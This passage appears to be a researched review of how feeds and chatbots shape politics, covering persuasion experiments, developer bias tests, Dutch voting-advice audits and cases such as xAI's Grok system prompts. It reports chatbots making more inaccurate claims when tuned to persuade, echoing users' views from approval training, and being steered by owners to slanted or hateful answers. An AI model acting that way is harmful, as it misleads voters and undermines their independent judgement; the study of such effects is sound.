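Letting users make this choice answers the objection about consent better than a hidden ranking does, but a user can also turn "tolerance" down to −1 and "power" up to 1. The feed she chose might then make her more hostile. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can suppress a value compared with other users, or adding posts that express opposing values but have broad appeal. Either safeguard would show people some things they had asked not to see, so a platform that used one would again need to tell them and explain why.

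## Tests of chatbots that answer political questions

Researchers have to test separately whether a chatbot changes voters' minds, favours one side or gives wrong information. A chatbot that treats left and right exactly alike can still be very persuasive when a campaign tells it what to argue, and it can still recommend a party that does not match a voter's views.

### Chatbots told to persuade

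The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from experiments in which researchers gave a chatbot a side to argue for. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports such experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the researchers recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election. Each person rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, before and after talking to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of them. The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful and to rely on facts.

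Vargiu and Nai's (2025) *Nature* commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, puts the average gain for the chatbot's candidate at 2 to 3 points. About a third of that gain remained a month later. People who had opposed the candidate moved further than existing supporters. For example, *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris in about six minutes, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

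David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the average American result was "not a huge effect". A shift on this scale also doesn't necessarily change a vote, since someone who moves from 20 to 24 still prefers the same candidate. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached 10 points or more. People have probably heard fewer arguments about psychedelics than about Trump, so a new one can change their views more.

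In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) investigated what makes a chatbot persuasive. They recruited 76,977 British adults to talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. Their ratings moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the chatbot's position than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained among recontacted participants who had talked to GPT-4o.

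Chatbots persuaded people more by supplying facts and evidence than by telling stories or appealing to their moral values. A chatbot told to supply information moved people 10.6 points, while one told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them 8.3. Tailoring the argument to what the chatbot knew about the person added just 0.4 points.

A model's size mattered less than how developers trained it. The researchers trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, enough to match or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign would therefore not need access to the largest models.

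It is less certain that conversation itself adds much. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues agree about tailoring but found conversation 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with one GPT model and 52% more with another. Their result probably deserves more weight because their sample was so large.

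### Persuasion and accuracy

Settings that made a chatbot more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was one of the most persuasive models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. When it was instructed to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of settings would shift people's views by 15.9 points and that 29.7% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0% across all the settings they tested.

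The false claims may be a by-product of making many claims quickly. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive. If that holds generally, a developer could remove falsehoods without making a model much less persuasive. In the simulated criminal trials by Wei and colleagues, however, penalising improper tactics made the model clearly less persuasive.

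Lin and colleagues found that accuracy also differed by side. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims in every country and with every model, despite the instruction to stay factual. Vargiu and Nai suggest that this is because the models' knowledge is uneven.

### Chatbots against expert humans

Human campaigners also persuade people, so a chatbot's effect matters most if it is larger than theirs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in nearly 19,000 text conversations involving 6,923 participants. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

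The AI models moved people about 13 points on policy questions, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could earn bonuses for beating the AI. Forty-three of them then had another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they moved people 9.7 points, but the improvement could be due to chance.

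The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. This finding bears on manipulation more directly than the size of the effect does, because people who agree to hear an argument have not agreed to be misled. The researchers also did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

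Most of the effect had faded by September 2026, when 2,782 participants rated the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

A separate experiment on donations showed the same pattern. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered another £1, and neither effect was detectable. A single conversation therefore seems to have little effect after several months, but nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

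### Ordinary use is a different case

A chatbot asked to explain a pension reform has no instruction to persuade, so it may argue less strongly for one side, but the user may also be less alert to persuasion. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. It is also unclear how many people would choose to debate policy with a chatbot for nine or fourteen minutes outside a study.

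Fewer studies cover ordinary use. Hackenburg and colleagues say that everyday conversations with chatbots can shift political views, citing two works, including Yousefi and Madsen's *How AI chatbots shape political attitudes when they are not prompted to persuade* (2026). The size of this shift is still much less certain than the effect of a chatbot told to persuade.

A political lean in a chatbot's ordinary answers would be worth measuring even if each answer had little influence, because so many people use these services that small effects could add up. In an invented example, a campaign's chatbot reaches 1% of voters and moves each of them by 10 points, which shifts the electorate by an average of 0.1 points. A popular assistant with a slight lean reaches 40% of voters and moves each by half a point, which shifts the average by 0.2 points. The assistant has twice the total effect, but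 hardly any user would notice it, and an experiment with a few thousand participants could easily miss it.

### How OpenAI measured bias in ChatGPT

In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company describes a test of about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, with five questions on each that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in their wording. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 on the basis of five faults:

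- dismissing the user's political view
- echoing and amplifying the user's view
- presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own
- covering only one side when several are legitimate
- refusing a political question without good reason

Among the older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Answers to neutral or slightly slanted questions showed little or no bias, and most of the bias appeared in answers to emotionally charged questions.

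Testing for the second fault, amplifying the user's view, is valuable because it could catch a chatbot that agrees with everybody, like the one Williams and colleagues trained on user approval. However, a single combined score hides the direction of any bias. If one model scores 0.1 on both liberal and conservative questions, and another scores 0.2 on liberal questions and 0 on conservative ones, both average 0.1, but only the second treats the two sides differently.

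OpenAI reported that strongly charged liberal questions pulled the models furthest from objectivity. This may be partly because the liberal and conservative questions are not exact mirror images. On border policy, the speaker in the charged liberal question accuses the country of racism and of letting children die, while the speaker in the conservative one speaks of an invasion and asks why the military is not involved. Researchers could attribute the difference to the models only if they knew the two versions were equally provocative.

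The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. People mostly use ChatGPT for things other than politics, so that percentage is hard to interpret. If 1% of answers concerned politics, a rate of 0.01% across all answers would mean that 1% of political answers showed signs of bias. The test also did not cover answers that use web search, where the choice of sources could introduce a slant.

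### How Anthropic compared six models

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with the prompts in each pair written from opposite political sides. They included requests for essays, stories, jokes and analyses of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, graded the answers. A pair counted as even-handed if both answers were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported.

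| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

A dash marks a value that Anthropic's text does not give. The company treats the top four models as about equal. Its comparison with GPT-5 is less reliable, because the Claude models ran with standing instructions to be politically balanced, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic says such instructions can make an appreciable difference. Llama had its own instructions and still scored far lower, so its result is harder to attribute to the test setup, though the score does not show which side its answers favoured.

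Even-handedness also does not limit how persuasive a chatbot can be. Anthropic says it has trained Claude since early 2024 on traits that include not producing rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". Yet Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Both can be true if its arguments did not alter views "unduly", and Anthropic allows businesses that build on Claude to configure it differently. But a chatbot that can argue persuasively for either party stops being neutral towards voters once somebody chooses which party it argues for.

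### Why a developer's own grade is weak evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided what counts as bias, wrote the questions, trained their models towards that standard and used one of their own models to grade the answers. An error in the standard can therefore go unnoticed at every stage. For example, if a company's models treat "undocumented immigrant" as neutral and "illegal immigrant" as loaded, a chatbot that always used the first term would get full marks from the company's grader, though many conservatives would object. A company can also choose whether to publish a bad result.

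Anthropic did more than OpenAI to meet this problem. It published its questions and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test, and it gave two rival models higher scores than its own. It also had GPT-5 grade a sample of the answers. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the models grade more consistently than people, which is true, but two models that learned from similar text may overlook the same biases. A panel of graders from both parties would be a better check, even if they agreed less often.

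Independent researchers have asked the public whether chatbots' answers are slanted. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes work by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. Because Democrats perceived it too, it is less convincing to explain the result as people mistaking unwelcome facts for bias. The result does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's scores, because a chatbot can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean left when someone asks an open question.

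All of these results are for models from 2025. By May 2026, the persuasion researchers were using newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A developer can also change a chatbot's political behaviour by giving it new instructions, without releasing a new model.

### Chatbots as voting advisers

Voting advice has a clearer standard than political balance because a chatbot should recommend the party that best matches the voter's stated views. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, tested four chatbots before the October 2025 parliamentary election and published the results in *AP warns*. The authority compared them with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established websites that match voters' answers with the parties' positions. Euronews (2025) reports that the authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in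 parliament.

The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. If the test had equal numbers of voter profiles for, say, 15 parties, perfect advice would put one of any two given parties first in about 13% of cases. According to AlgoSoc, parties such as BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK were practically invisible, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

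*Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (Dutch News, 2025) reports that the right-wing PVV came first in 30% of cases and the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%, so a test that only compared left with right would have found little wrong. The error affected voters who were closer to other parties, whom the chatbots sent to the largest party on their side. The two American evaluations would probably miss this kind of error because they place questions on a line from liberal to conservative.

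Chatbots gave very different answers when the question changed. In another Dutch test, described in IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for*, researchers asked the open question of which vote would be good for the Netherlands. ChatGPT named the progressive party D66 three-quarters of the time, and Grok usually named the conservative-liberal VVD. Both parties had barely appeared in the data protection authority's results. Gemini changed its advice, partly in response to the chat history, and Microsoft's Copilot declined to give any.

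Neither test therefore shows that ChatGPT "supports" a particular party. A profile full of policy positions and a vague question about the national interest call for different judgements. But voters have no reason to expect that a change of wording will change which party ChatGPT recommends, so the difference between the results is a reason not to rely on its advice.

The authority ran a similar test of the same four services before the municipal elections and found that they systematically overlooked local parties, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator warns AI chatbots ignore local parties ahead of municipal elections*. IO+ plausibly suggests that the services favour large parties because people discuss them more online. A model has very little text to learn from about a residents' party in one town.

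Researchers in Denmark reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. They report that chatbots including ChatGPT and Gemini tend to favour certain parties when people ask whom to vote for, which makes them unsuitable for election advice (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). This makes it less likely that the Dutch finding reflects only the Dutch parties or the authority's profiles.

The voting websites are also an imperfect standard, since parties help select StemWijzer's statements and write their own positions. But the websites ask everyone the same questions and let voters see why a party came first. Chatbots that give bad voting advice may still be good at explaining politics, because describing what the parties propose is easier for a chatbot than choosing among fifteen of them. The title of a 2026 paper by Luettgau and colleagues, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, states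 that conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet oneself.

### Whether a chatbot can be neutral

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no chatbot can be fully neutral. Their first philosophical reason is that neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance, that not everybody shares. A moderate answer is not neutral either, because moderation is a political position. Silence can help whichever side is already stronger. For instance, if chatbots refused to discuss any party, large parties would still have bigger advertising budgets than small ones. Nobody can fully verify neutrality either, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.

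The researchers also argue that the text and human ratings developers use for training contain political biases. They add that a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a model that is neutral on average could still give a particular user a slanted answer.

This is a convincing case against promising perfect neutrality, but it doesn't excuse every failure found in the tests. The philosophical difficulties with neutrality don't prevent a voting adviser from recommending the CDA to someone who agrees with it. Fisher and colleagues accept that neutrality comes in degrees and propose eight ways to approximate it.

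**Refusal** is the simplest approach. It suits requests for a personal voting recommendation, where chatbots perform badly and better tools exist, so Copilot's response in the Dutch test was more helpful than it looks. Refusal works badly as a general rule, because a chatbot that avoided everything political might not tell people where to vote or what their rights are. Refusing one side more often also creates a bias. A softer version gives related facts without answering the question, but these can also mislead. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the chatbot gives the current share, some readers will take that as an endorsement.

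Balanced presentation gives the user all the reasonable views on a question, but somebody has to decide which are reasonable, and a fair account of fifteen parties' housing policies would be too long for most people to read. Balance can also make a weak claim look as credible as a strong one. Fisher and colleagues note that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so giving them equal space could require including worse information. Balance is most useful where people disagree about values, such as how much tax the rich should pay, and least useful where records can settle the question.

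A chatbot could instead answer freely and disclose its slant, either on each answer or for the system as a whole. Disclosure respects users' right to judge for themselves, but the persuasion experiments suggest that it may not protect them. Participants could not tell accurate speakers from inaccurate ones, and Hackenburg and colleagues report that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. Labelling an answer as left-leaning might work better than labelling it as AI-generated. Developers would first need a reliable way to measure the lean, and Fisher and colleagues point out that no classifier designed for this exists.

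User choice can mean very different things. In *Intellectual freedom by design*, OpenAI describes settings for ChatGPT's tone and instructions and says that they do not change the facts. In the Stanford work, more users trusted the answers when models were prompted to be more neutral, so a simple "balanced" setting might be popular. Fisher and colleagues also consider a stronger version, in which each user gets a model that shares their political leaning. People tend to prefer such models, which is a danger because the answers could be hard to tell apart from the flattery that training on user approval produces.

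The opposite approach is to give everyone the same answer to the same question, whatever the chatbot knows about them:

answer(question, user from party A) ≈ answer(question, user from party B)

Outsiders can test whether a chatbot tells each side what it wants to hear by asking identical questions from accounts with different political histories. A chatbot that gives every account the same answer could still favour one party, so a developer would need to pass both this test and the paired-prompt test to rule out both problems.

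Competition between chatbots with different leanings might offset the bias of any single one, but only for people who consult several. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that the companies behind the most persuasive models can decide which positions those models will argue for. The companies would hold this power even if every campaign had equal access to the models. Anthropic uses standing instructions to make Claude balanced, but an owner can easily use such instructions to make a chatbot biased, as xAI's changes to Grok's instructions have shown.

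## Documented interference by companies, governments and outside campaigns

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publishes many of the instructions it gives its chatbot Grok, so outsiders can sometimes trace a change in Grok's answers to a particular sentence. Such direct evidence is rare. Most claims that somebody has captured a feed or chatbot rest on leaked documents, on dates that coincide, or on intelligence that the public cannot read. Even the strongest records are better evidence of what people did than of how anyone voted.

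### Facebook's 2018 change and the parties that adapted

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over passive viewing, citing research on well-being. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to report that the company was also motivated by a fall in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

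Facebook gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5 points, and a significant comment, message or reshare 30 points. It then multiplied these points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had moved from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. The team said it had done this because of Facebook's ranking change. Polish parties described a "social civil war" online, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had changed policy positions to do better on Facebook.

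Parties have a motive to blame Facebook for their own tone, and the 80% is a team's estimate of its own output. But the admission was unflattering, and Facebook's data scientists had reached a similar view from their own data, finding misinformation and toxicity unusually common among reshares. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages. This evidence is weaker because the rise followed the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, which could have caused it on their own.

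Staff proposed several remedies, concentrating on a part of the score that promoted posts predicted to draw comments or shares from people further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that weakening this part reduced false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook weakened it for civic and health information. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. By her account, he was open to a test but would not launch the extension if it materially reduced interactions. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content.

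It is less clear that Facebook's 2018 algorithm change benefited one party. Republican leaders complained to the company that June, and the right-wing site Breitbart lost 46% of its traffic in the first half of the year, while ABC News lost 12%. But a later study, reported in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, found that by early 2019 shares of local Republican parties' posts had possibly doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties, although the Democrats posted more. The researchers said the cause was hard to establish. The change may have hurt conservative publishers while helping local Republican parties, so saying that it "favoured the right" is misleading without distinguishing between the two.

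Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. That is true, but Facebook's staff had claimed only that the change rewarded outrage. The documents contain no sign that anyone wanted to help a political party. They show that by 2020 the company knew of the problem and had a partial remedy, but limited its use to protect an engagement target, so the drift from then on was at least partly a choice.

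### The boost to Elon Musk's posts

In February 2023 a tweet by President Biden about the Super Bowl got about 29 million views, while a similar one by Elon Musk, who then ran Twitter, got 9.1 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, based on insider interviews and documents, reports that about 80 people then worked through the night on the reach of his tweets. By the afternoon of Monday, 13 February, Twitter had multiplied his tweets' ranking scores by 1,000 and exempted them from its filters and from the limit that stops one account from flooding a feed.

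There may have been a real fault to correct. By some internal estimates, Musk's tweets appeared about half as often as they should have, though engineers also suspected that many people had blocked or muted him. Correcting that would take a factor of about two, whereas a factor of 1,000 could let his tweet tie with one predicted to be a thousand times more engaging.

Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a ‘disgruntled employee’*, reports that Musk called Platformer's article "bogus" and said Twitter would sue the employee he held responsible. Outside data nevertheless support much of Platformer's account. Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli (2024), in *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse*, found that views of Musk's tweets rose between 13 and 16 February to about four standard deviations above their level in the first week of the month.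 Views of Biden's tweets showed no such rise. Viewers were as likely to like Musk's tweets as before, so better tweets probably don't explain the increase. The rise began on the 13th, a day before the uproar, so people looking for his posts because of the uproar may have added to the rise but did not start it.

Milli and colleagues, who were collecting feeds from volunteers at the time, also found that the algorithm amplified Musk far more than any other account. The extra reach is well documented, but the explanation for it relies more on Platformer's insiders, whose account Musk disputes.

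This boost went to Musk, who was not a candidate, but it could have spread to others. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) examined real users' feeds and found that the algorithm gave more visibility to accounts Musk had replied to or retweeted. Right-leaning accounts gained too, but their advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for Musk's attention, paid verification and posting style. These factors help explain the advantage but don't show that it was harmless. If an owner mostly interacts with one side, boosting the owner can also boost that side, even if the algorithm has no rule about parties.

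### The jump in July 2024

Musk endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July 2024. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared his account with other prominent political accounts from January to October 2024 and found a structural break around the endorsement, a point after which the figures stay at a clearly different level.

| Increase after the break | Musk | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% |
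| Retweets | 238% | 152% |
| Likes | 186% | 130% |

Views of Musk's posts rose to 2.38 times their earlier level, compared with 1.57 times for the other accounts, so his growth factor was about 50% higher. For likes, it was only about 25% higher. His reach therefore grew faster than his popularity, as one would expect if X had shown his posts to more people, but curiosity about a newly partisan billionaire could have had the same effect.

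The endorsement also came on the day a gunman shot at Trump. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* objects that the working paper does not mention this, covers only ten accounts, and compares Republican commentators with Democratic officeholders, who may attract different audiences in a crisis. *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024) used view counts and found that X did not systematically change visibility by political view, although it did find differences between individual accounts, including Trump's and Harris's. Graham and Andrejevic accept that nobody can be sure of the cause without access to X's systems, and X did not answer a request for comment. The jump justifies an investigation, but it isn't evidence that anyone changed the algorithm.

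### What xAI told Grok in 2025

A chatbot's owner can change the political slant of its answers with a few sentences in the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. Four sets of instructions drew attention in 2025. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) covers most of the history.

| Date | What the instructions told Grok | xAI's explanation |
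|---|---|---|
| February | Ignore sources that say Musk or Trump spreads misinformation | An employee made the change; Musk was not involved |
| 14 May | Give a specific response on a political topic | An "unauthorized modification" |
| Early July | Assume that subjective views in the media are biased, and do not avoid "politically incorrect" claims | None needed, since xAI published these lines itself |
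| 7–8 July | Reflect the tone of the post it answers, be engaging, and do not fear giving offence | An update had brought back old instructions for 16 hours |

After the May change, Grok answered questions about baseball and taxes with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim Musk had been promoting. Somebody then deleted many of the replies, and xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The company never publicly identified who made the change, so outsiders cannot check its account or easily tell whether the person was a rogue employee or one trying to please Musk.

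On 8 July Grok praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI said the old instructions had led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its values and to echo hateful posts in the same thread. By this account, the episode looks more like the flattery that results from training on user approval than an order to favour anyone.

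The evidence that an owner intended to influence the answers is much stronger for the instructions of early July. In June Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, and he promised a fix. xAI then told Grok to distrust the media. Fortune (2025) reports that Grok soon told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that another time, after Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his own causes.

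The New York Times tested whether the instructions were responsible by putting 41 political questions to Grok under its successive system prompts, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mainly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version for businesses that ran without these instructions gave more neutral answers. The comparison is good evidence that the instructions caused the rightward shift in the public version, though the leftward shift on other questions shows that they steer answers imprecisely.

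Musk was quarrelling in public with Trump that summer, so Grok's lean followed its owner's opinions more closely than any party's orders. Its advice against electing Democrats still fits the definition of partisan capture. Whether users were also manipulated depends partly on what xAI had told them. The company promised political neutrality, so users who believed it had reason to object. Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* reports that by 2026 the company was advertising Grok as "the only non-woke AI in existence", which at least gave customers a rough idea of its slant.

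A measured partisan lean alone is much weaker evidence of intent. In an October 2026 test that required models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races, Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026). OpenAI's model had the larger lean, but there is no comparable record of an owner asking for it.

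### The US order on "woke AI"

A government can influence chatbots by deciding which ones to buy. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies purchase. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to give accurate answers to factual questions and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts models' answers.

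In guidance issued in December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, told them to put both principles into their contracts and to obtain documents from sellers, including an acceptable use policy and a description of the model. Sellers must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests. A seller that fails to comply can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system.

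Supporters see this as the government setting terms as a customer. Google's image generator drew historical figures with the wrong race in 2024, and a government has good reason to avoid a tool that gets facts wrong for ideological reasons. The order does not regulate what companies sell to anyone else, and the guidance relies mostly on disclosure. Andrew Hall also found that voters of both parties perceive a left-leaning slant in popular chatbots, which suggests that the complaint is not purely a Republican one.

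Critics reply that an order that names only one side's ideology is an odd standard of neutrality. Officials who answer to a president decide whether a model complies, and a company that fears losing contracts may avoid answers that displease those officials. The company may also give the public the model it built for the government if maintaining one model is cheaper than maintaining two.

The order's title leaves little doubt that the administration wanted to change the political content of models, but it does not prove that any model changed. Researchers could test this by running the same paired prompts on versions released before and after the order, though they would struggle to tell whether the order or a company's own wish to look balanced caused any difference. The disclosure rules are the most defensible part of the order, and they would protect users better if the public could read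 what sellers hand over.

### Who controls TikTok's American feed

A 2024 US law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the app's American operation or see it banned. In January 2026 a joint venture took over. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps just under 20%. Under the terms TikTok announced, the venture retrains the recommendation algorithm on American users' data and decides which content to remove, while Oracle stores the algorithm in its own data centres.

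Supporters defend the deal as a preventive measure that closes a route China's government could have used to alter what roughly half of Americans see. During the litigation, the US government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States.

Critics think the deal moved the same power closer to the White House. Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison is an ally of Trump, whose administration negotiated the terms. Trump said he would make the feed entirely "MAGA" if he could, then added that every group would get fair treatment. Within days of the transfer, users complained that TikTok was hiding posts critical of the administration. The company blamed a power failure at a data centre.

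A power failure can explain a few days of problems, and neither the ownership nor the joke is evidence of what the algorithm does. Retraining makes deliberate bias harder to identify, because a model trained only on Americans' behaviour would recommend different videos even if nobody wanted it to favour a party. The 2024 audit, in which test accounts recorded a Republican skew, provides a baseline from before the transfer. Repeating it could show whether the skew has changed under the new owners, but not whether anyone ordered the change.

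### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had been far behind in the polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. On 4 December the president declassified intelligence summaries about his rise on TikTok. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

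According to the summaries, about 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one user had paid $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. Influencers took money to describe an ideal president without naming anyone, and comments under their videos then named Georgescu. The videos lacked the labels required for political advertising. Such a campaign exploits a feed that rewards early activity, because coordinated comments can make a video look popular and real users then spread it.

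Intelligence officials compared the campaign to Russian operations elsewhere but did not publish evidence that Russia had run this one. The Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the governing National Liberal Party had paid for one of the influencer campaigns, whose hashtag ended up promoting Georgescu. The party denied that it had meant to help him.

The evidence of coordination and undisclosed payment is therefore strong, but the evidence of who directed the campaign is weaker. The campaign's effect on votes is unknown. Georgescu finished nearly four percentage points ahead of the candidate in third place, so he would still have reached the run-off if the campaign had won him only two or three points. He might also have done well on TikTok because many voters were angry with the established parties. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law,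 warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone, and noted that it is hard to prove how an online campaign affected a result. The European Commission has opened proceedings over TikTok's handling of the election, but these concern the platform's duties, not the validity of the vote.

### Fake accounts and fake videos in the 2026 midterms

The clearest case from the November 2026 American elections involved two fabricated videos that made accusations against a Democratic Senate candidate. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how they spread. An account with few followers posted them on X in October, and 15 automated accounts immediately shared the post. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos themselves, and other accounts spread those posts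 in replies to politicians and journalists. One video had about 857,000 views within 24 hours.

By late the next day, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large ones, and the other two had removed their posts. Most of any damage had presumably happened by then. Darren Linvill of Clemson University and several other research groups attribute the videos to a Russian operation known as Storm-1516, which had made similar accusations against Tim Walz in 2024. They base this on the operation's known methods, including using AI to replace actors' faces and relying on accounts that spread its earlier stories. The view count does not show how many people believed the videos or how many views came from X's recommendations.

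Counting fake accounts can exaggerate a campaign's reach. The monitoring company Cyabra examined about 274,000 posts on six races across four platforms and judged that roughly one in nine showed signs of inauthentic activity. But real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026). If the fake share of posts on X was also one in nine, an average fake post got about a sixtieth of the views of a real one. The accounts attacked candidates of both parties, and the researchers found no evidence that they changed votes. Associated Press' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) reports that Linvill likewise saw "no chance" that Spamouflage, a network linked to China, would tip the balance.

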